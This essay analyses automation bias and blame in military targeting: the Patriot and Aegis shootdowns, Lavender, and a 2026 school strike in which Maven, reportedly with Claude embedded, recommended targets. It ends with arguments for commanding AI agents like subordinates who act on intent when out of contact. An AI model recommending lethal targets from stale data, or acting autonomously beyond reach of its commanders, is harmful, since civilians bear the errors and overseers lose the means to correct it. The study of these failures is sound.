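The strong claim about culture is that two institutions will use the same machine differently because they teach different defaults. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), comes close to testing this by comparing the US Army's Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them. Each has a mode in which the system picks out threats and a person orders each engagement, and another in which the system fires by itself unless a person stops it. The researchers argue that the Army taught a bias towards the system and the Navy a bias towards the human. But they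 treat doctrine, procedure and training as a single organisational factor, so even a perfect contrast between the services would not isolate the effect of culture.

### How the Army came to trust Patriot

Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the Army's side in *Patriot Wars*. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where there is more traffic and objects are easier to confuse. Early studies that Hawley took part in supported the view that the automatic mode was too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance was to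 leave that mode off.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for crews to work through each engagement by hand, so crews switched to automatic mode. The Army was delighted with Patriot, although outside scientists soon disputed how many Scuds it had hit. Hawley thinks the Army's self-congratulation led to complacency and then to unwarranted trust. In 1992 he wrote a paper urging caution about the automatic mode, but he did not persuade the people who developed the system and its training. The Army then used less experienced crews and trained them less. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, official guidance had made automatic engagement the default.

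The order of events suggests that the belief came before the rule, as we would expect if culture shaped the rule. But the Army's task had also changed. The slower mode was close to useless against ballistic missiles, so a sensible officer who understood Patriot's limits might also have changed the rule. The new task can't justify cutting the training of the people who had to notice when the system was wrong.

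Hawley has a stake in the story because the Army ignored his warning, but he had put that warning in a paper. A warrant officer on the Army's later inquiry told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong in 2003. Major General Michael Vane, then chief of air defence artillery, had similar worries. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*, he asked for an assessment in 2004 because he saw a lack of vigilance in Patriot crews and an "unwarranted trust in automation".

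### Two shootings in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Kahn and colleagues attribute both shootings to crews who trusted the system too much. The two shootings look rather different when examined step by step.

In the first case, Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Such a missile would have been heading for the battery, so the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they did. Their training had consisted largely of what the Army's board of inquiry called "rote drills", which rewarded fast, correct procedure over judgement. Kahn and colleagues add that in some of the incidents a person confirmed the system's mistaken engagement. They are probably referring to the Tornado, because Hawley reports that the batteries in the second case were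 in automatic mode.

Hawley gives no timings for either shooting, but Vane described the crews' working day in an email as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". If a crew had about a minute to act, a drill to follow and assurances from their service that the system was reliable, they would need an unusual reason to hold fire.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Then radar interference produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant to prepare for a shot, but with the system in automatic, readying the launchers had the same effect as ordering one,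 and the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile. As the interceptor neared the place where one should have been, it switched on its seeker and homed in on the F-18.

Too much trust explains the first shooting much better than the second. By the time the F-18 was shot down, commanders already doubted the system and had added a human check. The tactical director had not yet decided to fire, so he was not accepting a machine's recommendation. Either he did not know which mode the batteries were in or he forgot. The check failed because he missed the second meaning that an ordinary phrase had acquired, and he would not have learned of it by being more sceptical of Patriot.

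Hawley counts the two aircraft among 11 engagements of supposed ballistic missiles, which is a terrible error rate. But if the other nine were real missiles, a crew that paused over every classification might have let one through. Hawley acknowledges that crews facing a mass missile attack can fail by trusting the automation too little.

After the second shooting, the Air Force, which controls Patriot's operations, withdrew the units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Because ballistic missiles often arrive before crews can get permission, this effectively took Patriot out of the war. Within a few weeks, crews had gone from firing by default when the system indicated a threat to hardly firing at all.

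### The Vincennes

As evidence of the Navy's default, Kahn and colleagues point out that several qualified sailors help identify each radar track and that a training manual warns them about faulty equipment. But the manual dates from 1991, three years after the Navy's best-known Aegis disaster, so it can't show what that crew had learned, and the Navy may have written it partly in response. The manual also instructs sailors who are short of time and can't get the right identification signal to assume that the contact is an enemy, so it doesn't simply favour human judgement.

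On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes, its logs and the crew's testimony.

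Aegis detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away. Within about three minutes, an operator had queried its transponder, a radio device that replies with an identifying code. The reply was a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced an F-14. The ship sent warnings on distress frequencies, but nobody answered. At 20 miles the captain, Will Rogers, had permission to fire but waited. At about 15 miles, a petty officer who coordinated tactical information began reporting that the aircraft was descending. Rogers turned the firing key 20 to 30 seconds later, and the missiles killed about 290 people. He had known of a possible threat for about four minutes, but the general who reviewed the case estimated that he really had less than a minute to decide.

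| | What the watch team reported | What the investigation established |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | A military code that Iranian F-14s used | The airliner sent only code 6760, in a mode that civil and military aircraft share |
| Height | Falling in the last half-minute | Climbing steadily to 13,500 feet |
| Speed | Increasing, as in an attack | About 380 knots at impact |
| Route | Leaving the airway to attack | Three to four miles off the centre of an airway 20 miles wide |

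The false code probably came from another aircraft. The operator had set his instrument to receive replies from the distance of the airfield, and that setting did not change as the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The investigators couldn't confirm this.

The report is a government's investigation of its own forces. The investigators had no flight recorder or other Iranian evidence, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in his endorsement, held Iran principally responsible. But the tapes reflect badly on the crew, and sailors on a nearby frigate confirmed both the climb and the real code.

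### Whether Aegis "identified" an airliner

Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2018 magazine article, write that Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. The official investigation supports only the climb. In his endorsement, the chairman wrote that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could tell one type of aircraft from another, and that people still had to make that judgement. Aegis could apply rules that sorted tracks into categories such as friend or assumed enemy, but one rule aboard the *Vincennes* covered only aircraft above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots. A standing directive labelled every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Then, after the operator's announcement, somebody entered the airliner into the system as an F-14, so a sailor who trusted the label on the screen would have made the same mistake as the crew.

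Press coverage at the time was more accurate. In 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that the crew had misinterpreted Aegis data on the aircraft's altitude, speed and bearing. Aegis supplied measurements, and the crew had to identify the aircraft from them. The case would be a clear example of algorithm aversion if Aegis had identified an airliner and the crew had overruled it.

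Most of those measurements did little to distinguish an airliner from a military aircraft. Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400 knots, and an Airbus climbed at 350 to 370. Iranian military aircraft sometimes used the shared transponder mode and followed civil airways. The steady climb was the best sign of an airliner, although the chairman noted that an aircraft at that height could still have attacked.

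The most important mistake to explain is the one about the aircraft's height. The petty officer's own console would have shown the aircraft rising. The officer who advised the captain on air defence had the same reading in front of him but passed on the petty officer's report without looking. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had worked with these sailors and knew them to be reliable. A military doctor and a physiologist who reviewed the evidence suggested that the petty officer, already sure that an F-14 was attacking, may have disregarded information that didn't fit.

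This weakens the simple contrast between the services. The *Vincennes* crew followed one machine reading, the false transponder code, as readily as any Patriot crew followed a classification, but they did not read the altitude. If the Navy had taught them a bias towards humans, it led them to believe a shipmate's shout over a number on a screen, which did not require them to distrust Aegis.

Two senior reviewers then disagreed about whether the adviser should have checked the report himself, and their disagreement is better evidence about culture than the shooting is. General George Crist, the regional commander, criticised him for not glancing at his console. The chairman wrote that officers can't double-check every report in the heat of battle and must rely on their teams, though he also wanted a senior officer to confirm important reports just before a ship fires. Evidently, an American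 officer in 1988 could respectably assume either that a professional verifies reports himself or that he trusts his watch team, so it is hard to attribute one default to a whole service.

A whole service may also be too large to treat as one culture, because a submarine crew's habits may not tell us much about a cruiser crew's. Hawley names nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks among the "high-reliability organisations", which prevent disasters in complex and unpredictable work by staying wary of small errors. He says Patriot units have never met that standard. He also notes that several high-reliability organisations had to build subcultures that put them at odds with their parent institutions.

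### Interface, training and workload

A sceptic could explain most of this by equipment, conditions and inexperience rather than culture. The large screens on the *Vincennes* did not show height, so officers had to look away from the battle to read it on a smaller display. The chairman recommended changing this. One gun had jammed, so the crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats. The turn threw books and loose equipment off the desks. The voice circuit was crowded and failing. None of these sailors had been in combat on this ship before.

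Training was also at fault, though less obviously, because the Navy had given the ship its highest readiness rating. The *Vincennes* had deployed at short notice and missed two exercises designed for the Gulf. In a large air exercise that the crew did complete, they told friendly aircraft from attackers mainly by a coded signal that friendly military aircraft send, so they got little practice in recognising an airliner from its climb. Rogers had also moved his best air-defence officer to sit beside him, which left an inexperienced officer in the post that should have provided a second check.

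The same interpretation could apply to Patriot. Its automatic mode was nearly all or nothing and gave crews few chances to intervene. A 2005 Defense Science Board review, which Kahn and colleagues summarise, found fault with the displays, software and protocols as well as the philosophy of operation.

*Machine Failing* (2024) traces such accidents to how armed forces buy and develop software. Its cases include the *Vincennes*, the 2003 Patriot shootings and an earlier Patriot failure, in which the computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect soldiers to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The article concludes that a better Army culture could not have prevented the accident. That is persuasive about the soldiers at the console, who had no way of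 seeing the fault, but less so about the development office, where nobody had corrected the specialists' wrong belief about how soldiers used the computer.

The Army's response after 2003 gives a rough test of the two explanations. Hawley reports that the Army accepted that Patriot is not always right, added oversight to decisions to fire, and began to teach trainees how to question the system's classifications. But it barely lengthened training and kept moving soldiers out of the job before they became expert. By 2017, errors like those of 2003 were still occurring in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script. On this evidence, telling people to doubt a machine doesn't give them the skill to doubt it at the right moment. However, Hawley gives no error rates, so the errors may have become rarer. Soldiers' private assumptions may also have changed less than the curriculum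 did.

A civilian case shows that an institution can accept a machine's errors even when it has plenty of time to think. Kahn and colleagues also describe the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Prosecutions take months, so a one-minute decision or a ship's crowded voice circuit cannot explain the error. People in the institution kept believing the computer's records despite substantial evidence against them, even though this meant believing that hundreds of branch managers had turned to theft. The institution's managers may also have had reasons to protect the system that had little to do with trusting it.

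Culture probably acts partly through the factors that the sceptic prefers. An army that believes its system is nearly infallible will see little reason to pay for long courses, redesign a display or keep a good operator in her post for another year. In Hawley's account of Patriot, the belief came first and the cuts to training followed. But the US Army was also shrinking after the Cold War, and might have cut training whatever it thought of Patriot.

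Researchers could separate these influences by giving Army and Navy air-defence crews of similar experience the same unfamiliar console and the same hours of instruction, then inserting wrong classifications into a simulated attack. If the Army crews still followed more of the wrong classifications, the difference would have to come from something the crews already had before the training. The West Point experiment can't settle this, because it compared cadets with civilians, not one service with another.

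### Exercises and user counts

An institution can also teach a default on purpose. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 CSET study by Probasco, who also worked on the Patriot and Aegis comparison, describes one attempt. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps built its targeting practice around the Maven system through the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which began in 2020. Soldiers and developers worked on the software together during and between exercises, so people who found a fault could expect somebody to fix it. Probasco's main finding is that, by users' accounts, about 20 people could match a targeting cell that had needed some 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

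The finding doesn't show how often those 20 people caught a bad target. Repeated use should help, since Hawley thinks crews have to learn from experience when to trust a system. But he also wants "tough cases" in training. Repeating an exercise in which the software is always right, or the fastest team wins, would teach soldiers to accept the software's output.

In 2026 the Pentagon has been reporting its progress largely by how many people use Maven and GenAI.mil. Once commanders start comparing units by these figures, accepting answers without checking them could become the default, even though the figures don't require it, because an hour spent checking an answer adds nothing to the count.

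Suppose two planning sections each have 40 hours of staff time a week for work with an agent. One asks it 200 questions and uses the answers without checking them. The other asks 80, spends the remaining time checking the answers, and finds six serious errors. The first section ranks well ahead on usage. If the general praises it at the weekly meeting, the second section will probably check less the next week, even though no one has written a rule against questioning the agent. Officers who arrive next year may never learn that anyone used to check.

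A usage target can also do some good. People who never use a system can't discover where it fails, and an officer who has used one daily for six months may have better reasons to doubt it than a colleague who avoids it on principle. Much depends on what else the institution counts. If commanders asked for the number of errors found as well as the number of users, the second section's week would count as work.

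Maven's users have also just come out of the campaign against Iran, which officials describe as a success. Patriot crews had also come out of a successful war in 1991, and the Army made the mistake of treating that success as a reason to train them less. The comparison doesn't prove that today's staffs have become complacent, and Maven only recommends, whereas Patriot could fire. It would help to know whether new Maven users get more hours of practice than earlier users did, and how many of those hours they spend on cases in which the software is wrong.

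## Who answers for accepting or overriding

Practice on cases where the software is wrong can teach an officer to recognise a bad assessment. Whether he rejects it also depends on what he expects to happen to him if he is mistaken.

### Cause, responsibility, answerability and blame

After a disaster, people tend to confuse causing the outcome with being responsible, answerable or blamed for it. Someone or something causes an outcome if it would not have happened without their contribution. A person is responsible for it if he had a duty to do the task that went wrong. He is answerable if he must explain the decision and bear its consequences, and he is blamed if other people hold the outcome against him, rightly or not. *Check the box!*, a civilian study of hiring, makes much the same distinction between responsibility and answerability, which it calls accountability. It treats accountability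 as an obligation to explain and justify a decision, often imposed by law or an organisation, whereas people can take on responsibility for a task themselves.

Suppose the division crosses at the southern site on the agent's advice and loses eleven vehicles to mines. A software update the week before had dropped the engineers' latest minefield report from the agent's data. The update caused the loss, because nobody would have chosen the site if they had seen that report. The major had a duty to compare the agent's map with the engineers' and didn't, so he is responsible. The commander chose the site and has to explain why to an inquiry, so she is answerable, although her staff gave her no reason to doubt the map. The soldiers in the vehicles blame the captain, because his name is beside the assessment in the log.

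Regulations can specify in advance who will be answerable, but the captain deciding at 03:40 still has to guess whom the soldiers will blame.

### A model of blame

Suppose an officer thinks a recommendation has probability *p* of being wrong. Accepting it is then a mistake with probability *p*, and overriding it is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*. If both mistakes do equal harm, he should override when *p* exceeds 0.5.

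Now let a wrong override bring him blame *B*<sub>o</sub> and a wrong acceptance *B*<sub>a</sub>. If he wants only to minimise the blame he can expect, he overrides when

$$(1-p)\,B_o < p\,B_a, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{B_o}{B_o + B_a}.$$

If a wrong override brings four times the blame of a wrong acceptance, a commander who wants to minimise blame will override only when *p*, his estimate of the probability that the advice is wrong, exceeds 4/(4+1), or 0.8. At *p* = 0.7, he expects 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 units of blame from overriding and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 from accepting, so he accepts advice that he thinks is probably wrong. Over 100 such cases, he makes about 70 mistakes instead of the 30 he would make by overriding. If the ratio is reversed, the threshold falls to 0.2, and he overrides advice that he thinks is 70 per cent likely to be right.

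The first officer already judges the machine accurately, so teaching him more about its weaknesses would not help much. Someone reading his log would probably still diagnose automation bias.

The model assumes that the officer cares only about blame. If he also counts the harm from either mistake as five units, the threshold drops from 0.8 to (4+5)/(4+1+10), or 0.6. The model also leaves out any credit for being right and any third option, though a real officer can often wake someone or send for another picture. Finally, it assumes that he can estimate *p* reasonably well, which may be hard when the agent is new.

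Another assumption is that both mistakes are equally likely to be discovered. A headquarters that blamed both equally but reviewed every override and only one acceptance in four would unintentionally produce the same threshold of 0.8. Differences in detection can also favour overriding, because a commander who rejects a genuine target may never learn that it was genuine, while a strike on a school is reported around the world.

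The two errors often do unequal harm too. If hitting a school is nine times as bad as sparing an arms depot, rejecting the target is right once the probability *p* that it is a school exceeds 0.1. Unequal blame is therefore not a fault in itself, but it distorts decisions when the ratio of blame differs from the ratio of harm.

### Experiments on accountability

Psychologists have tested whether making people answerable reduces automation bias, mostly in simulated cockpits. The errors this bias causes are easy to produce. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates tracked a target, watched gauges and followed a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments were always accurate.

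The students with the aid followed its wrong directives in 3.92 of 6 cases on average. They also missed 2.44 of the 6 events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. They guessed that its directives were right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94, so overrating the aid does not explain these errors. Using it made sense, because students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall (88.7 out of 100, against 83.7), but they were wrong to stop looking at the gauges.

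*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported that people who saw themselves as accountable showed less automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues then tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that holding them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only when they went back over the data. Careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, in which case telling a careless pilot that he is accountable would achieve little.

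Civilian hiring research supports the same conclusion. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study in which reminding users that the final decision was theirs did not improve their choices, but telling them about the tool's error rates and biases did. The form of accountability may also matter. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* cites a meta-analysis of performance ratings in which the effect of accountability varied with whom the raters answered to and what they had to do.

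All of these tasks were civilian, and none of the experiments tests the blame model directly. They made people answerable for their performance in general, which raises the blame for both wrong overrides and wrong acceptances. Multiplying both by ten does not change the threshold, but it gives people a stronger reason to check, and checking moves *p* closer to 0 or 1, where the threshold matters less. A direct test would be to fine some participants four times as much for a wrong override as for a wrong acceptance, and reverse the fines for the rest.

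### Which mistake brings more blame

Evidence is also limited on whether observers blame an officer more for wrongly accepting a machine's advice or for wrongly overriding it. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people judge harmful inaction less harshly than equally harmful action. This should reduce the blame for overriding when an officer rejects a proposed strike, because he takes no action. But if the agent recommends holding fire, accepting its advice is the inaction and should draw less blame. The relative blame for the two mistakes may therefore depend on what the machine recommends.

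*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* summarises an experiment that found the opposite for a human in a military setting. Participants read about a drone pilot who could launch a strike that would stop a terrorist attack but endanger a child, or cancel it and risk the attack. They held the pilot far more responsible for cancelling than for launching, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. Perhaps they thought a pilot is there to carry out strikes and needs a special reason not to. A general who has ordered a rapid air campaign might take the same view of a planner who keeps removing targets.

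The participants judged decisions in a dilemma with no machine advice to follow or reject. The model's four-to-one ratio is therefore only an illustration, and the real ratio could favour either mistake.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator. She calls this a moral crumple zone because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

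1. Designers, managers and regulators share control of a complex automated system with its operator.
2. The operator can act only on what the displays show and what the automation allows, so her own control is limited.
3. After an accident, officials and journalists concentrate on what the operator did.
4. She therefore takes more blame than her control warrants, and people with as much control or more take less.

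Elish's main early case is a civilian one, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and drained cooling water from the reactor. Two days earlier, a worker had mistakenly left another valve closed after a test, and nothing in the control room showed its position. The operators also had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so they had to infer its level from a different tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core's uranium melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission later wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures".

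The case supports the first two steps well. The evidence for the third is selected headlines and quotations, and Elish acknowledges that the same commission also traced the accident to systemic problems. The fourth depends on how much blame the operators deserved, which she cannot measure. She agrees that their actions made the accident worse.

Experiments with imagined car crashes provide a more controlled test. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* asked people to rate the responsibility of a driver, her automated car and its manufacturer on separate 100-point scales. Participants blamed drivers for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided. In *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants held the supervisor of a supervised AI more responsible than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. Assigning a person to watch a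 machine thus increases the blame she can expect. That may be fair if she had a real chance to intervene, but not if she had only two seconds to do so.

Defenders of military practice reply that a commander's answerability doesn't depend on how much the machine did. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, expects armed forces to write rules for accidents with autonomous systems, just as they have rules for ships that run aground. A US Navy F/A-18 pilot keeps her hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because the computer flies the launch more safely, yet she remains responsible. In civil aviation, American regulations also hold pilots legally responsible even while software is flying the aircraft, according to Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016). Nyholm (2017) argues in *Attributing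 Agency to Automated Systems* that because people initiate, supervise and manage what military robots do, there is much less reason to fear that nobody will be responsible.

This reply answers the fear that nobody will have to explain a machine's error. A rule about answerability only partly addresses Elish's complaint that people blame the wrong person. In the minefield example, the rule brings the commander before the inquiry, but the captain's colleagues can still blame him, and a promotion board may hold the incident against him. The rule directs an inquiry up the chain of command, away from the person nearest the machine. Holding the commander answerable is also fairer than holding an operator answerable, because she can change the staffing and procedures, while he has to work with what he finds on his shift. An inquiry can look past both of them, as the Army did after the Patriot shootings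 when it changed its training and oversight.

An operator who expects to be blamed whether he accepts or overrides the machine's recommendation has no particular reason to favour either, but he does have a reason to avoid the job or keep his name out of the log.

### Approval times in Gaza

An operator's control depends partly on how much time she has to review a recommendation. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported unnamed intelligence officers' claims that software called Lavender marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The most widely quoted claim was that officers spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving it as a target. Gospel, a related system, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described its systems as tools for analysts. On paper, legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence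 officers revise suggested targets, and only a commander can decide to use force.

Kahn and colleagues cite later reporting from 2024 and consider it "likely incorrect" that operators had only seconds to decide. They read Israel's use of Lavender as reflecting how much confidence its commanders required before a strike. They say this in a footnote and leave the wider controversy aside, so it is not a full rebuttal. The use of software to help produce targets is well established, but the claim that operators had 20 seconds remains an allegation, and confirming or refuting it would require the system's records.

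The two accounts place the important decision with different people. Suppose commanders accept any name the system rates as at least 90 per cent likely to be a militant (the figure is invented). If the ratings are accurate, about one in ten names near that cut-off will be wrong, and the commanders have accepted this in advance. An officer who then approves a wrong name is carrying out their decision, and calling him the human who decided would put him in Elish's crumple zone. Both accounts could be true, since a commander who has accepted an error rate may see little point in a long review of each name.

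Shereshevsky, whose experiment found no automation bias, worries more about scale than about officers approving targets without scrutiny. In his illustration, human analysts might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while a machine could find 50 in a day. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve those 50 in about 17 minutes. Spending an hour on each would take more than six officers working eight-hour shifts. The time spent on each target therefore depends partly on staffing, which may be decided by someone who never sees a target.

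The law of armed conflict permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, so a commander can reject a correct recommendation without making an error. She may never have to explain a refusal when a system supplies a few targets a month, but she may have to justify every one when it supplies 50 a day and her superior counts strikes. Shereshevsky argues that this pressure weakens restraint, but the argument is theoretical and he has not tested it.

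### Review in the Iran campaign

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, a US strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, and other counts are higher. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) reports that satellite images show the building inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated them between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website. An unnamed official told Michigan Public (2026) that an early US assessment found the United States at fault. A formal investigation followed, and investigators planned to interview everyone from the strike's planners to those who carried it out.

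The Pentagon has not published the results, so the fullest account comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) reports that an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the school as a military facility. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* adds that the order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets, and that the military had reduced its civilian-protection staff. Some people at Central Command, which ran the campaign, also relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

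If the officials are right, this was an error of omission, in which the staff saw no warning and assumed there was no problem. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Each side could therefore believe checking the age of the intelligence was the other's job. *Check the box!* describes a similar effect in individuals, who feel less responsible for a task when they share it with an automated system.

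Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports former officials' view that people were at fault. It also explains why a reviewer might have missed the error. Someone working from the outdated record had little reason to doubt the target without comparing new satellite images with old ones. In the blame model, *p* looked close to zero. Changing the penalties for accepting and overriding would have made no difference to such a reviewer unless it also gave her a reason, and the time, to look for a newer image.

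How much the software contributed remains disputed. The Decoder reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. On 23 October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) still described AI's role in the strike as unresolved, although Bloomberg had reported that Maven recommended the site.

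In March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether a human had verified the accuracy of the target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has said that humans kept final authority over what to attack and when. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human made the final decision on Minab. Neither statement answers the question, because a person can approve a target without verifying it.

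The pace of the campaign doesn't settle the question either. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If 50 teams had reviewed those targets around the clock, they could have spent about 72 minutes on each. Analysts had probably prepared many of the targets long before the war, so some reviews may have been thorough but years old.

The law requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, though its report is not binding. Both blame the United States or its military, as does an article in Lawfare, which cites a lack of institutional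 commitment to reducing civilian harm.

These accounts don't fit Elish's prediction very well, since they assign blame far beyond the last person to handle the target. But spreading blame across an institution can leave nobody in particular responsible for explaining the decision. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July, more than 120 days after the strike, that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been struck. Even when rules make a commander answerable, her superiors still have to require her to explain what she decided.

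The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Palantir has built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Staff now have better grounds to expect Maven to catch stale intelligence, but a reviewer who sees no flag will also have less reason to open the old images herself.

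## Whether a machine agent can be commanded like a subordinate

The tools that Central Command adopted after Minab check intelligence, and people make the decisions. If an agent has permission to act, somebody has to tell it beforehand what to achieve and how far it may go. Officers do this with human subordinates every day, and some now propose to do the same with software.

### Mission command

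Mission command is the practice of stating a purpose and leaving subordinates to choose the method. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) traces the practice to Prussian reforms after Napoleon's victory at Jena. The reformers saw that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. After decades of argument, the German army wrote mission command into its drill regulations in 1888.

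Joint Base Langley-Eustis lists seven principles of the American doctrine: competence, trust, shared understanding, mission orders, commander's intent, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Suppose a colonel sends a captain and his company to a hill to protect a river crossing. Her intent is to keep enemy observers from seeing the bridge until the division is across. Her mission order names the hill and a deadline but no route. The captain knows why the hill matters, so he and the colonel have a shared understanding. If he finds the observers on the next hill instead, disciplined initiative requires him to depart from the order and go there. The colonel has accepted the risk that he will sometimes guess wrong, and she will back him if he guessed sensibly.

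This kind of command requires mutual trust. The Army defines that trust as shared confidence that people "can be relied on and are competent in performing their assigned tasks" (quoted in From the Green Notebook's *The Science and Art of Command*, 2022). The German version required a great deal of it, because officers were expected to act on what they saw even if this violated earlier orders.

Armies praise mission command more than they practise it. While the Army was rewriting the doctrine, General Townsend admitted that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". Anyone who wants to extend mission command to machines is applying a standard that human headquarters often fail to meet.

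### The case for commanding agents

The argument for commanding machine agents like subordinates is that they now pursue goals and choose their own methods, and armed forces have spent two centuries learning to direct people who do the same. On this view, armed forces should give agents the commander's intent, qualify them for missions and supervise them like junior officers, instead of issuing them as equipment, like radios.

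A 2026 essay in War on the Rocks makes the case most forcefully. Its author, who has led military cyber missions, commands dozens of agents in his basement as a hobby. Their mission is to buy underpriced AI hardware before scalpers hoard it for sale to China. He defines an "agentic warfighter" as a model with intent and scaffolding (the tools, memory and planning loops that let the model act).

His hardest requirement is that subordinates carry out the commander's intent when nobody can reach them. An agent that runs on a company's distant servers cannot meet this requirement once an enemy cuts the link. It also fails if the company and the government have a dispute, as they did this year when federal agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's models. He therefore wants units to hold and retrain the models themselves.

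*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar position from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many people in that debate want "meaningful human control", which usually means that a person can follow what a machine is doing and step in. Jamming can make that impossible, and waiting for a person gives up much of the machine's speed. The paper proposes that the commander set the purpose and limits in advance and let the machine act within them.

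Some agents choose their own methods, but many in a headquarters have little choice in how they work. The agent on the division's night shift only ranks crossing sites, so it is more like a staff analyst than a company commander. It would become a candidate for mission command if it could, for example, send a drone to look at the guns.

The further inference that an agent can be commanded is weaker, because armies also direct things that choose their own methods without commanding them. A mine-detection dog, for example, finds its own way across a field. The War on the Rocks essay points out that the Army calls such dogs a tool, yet gives dog teams missions and tracks their readiness. Those missions go to the team, however, and only the handler receives the commander's intent. The comparison supports putting an agent under a handler at least as well as it supports giving the agent its own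 post.

The basement is also a low-stakes place to test the idea. If an agent there misreads its commander's intent, he ends up with a graphics card he didn't want. He writes that he learned to convey intent through failure and refinement, which is believable, but he doesn't say how many times he failed.

### Intent and instructions

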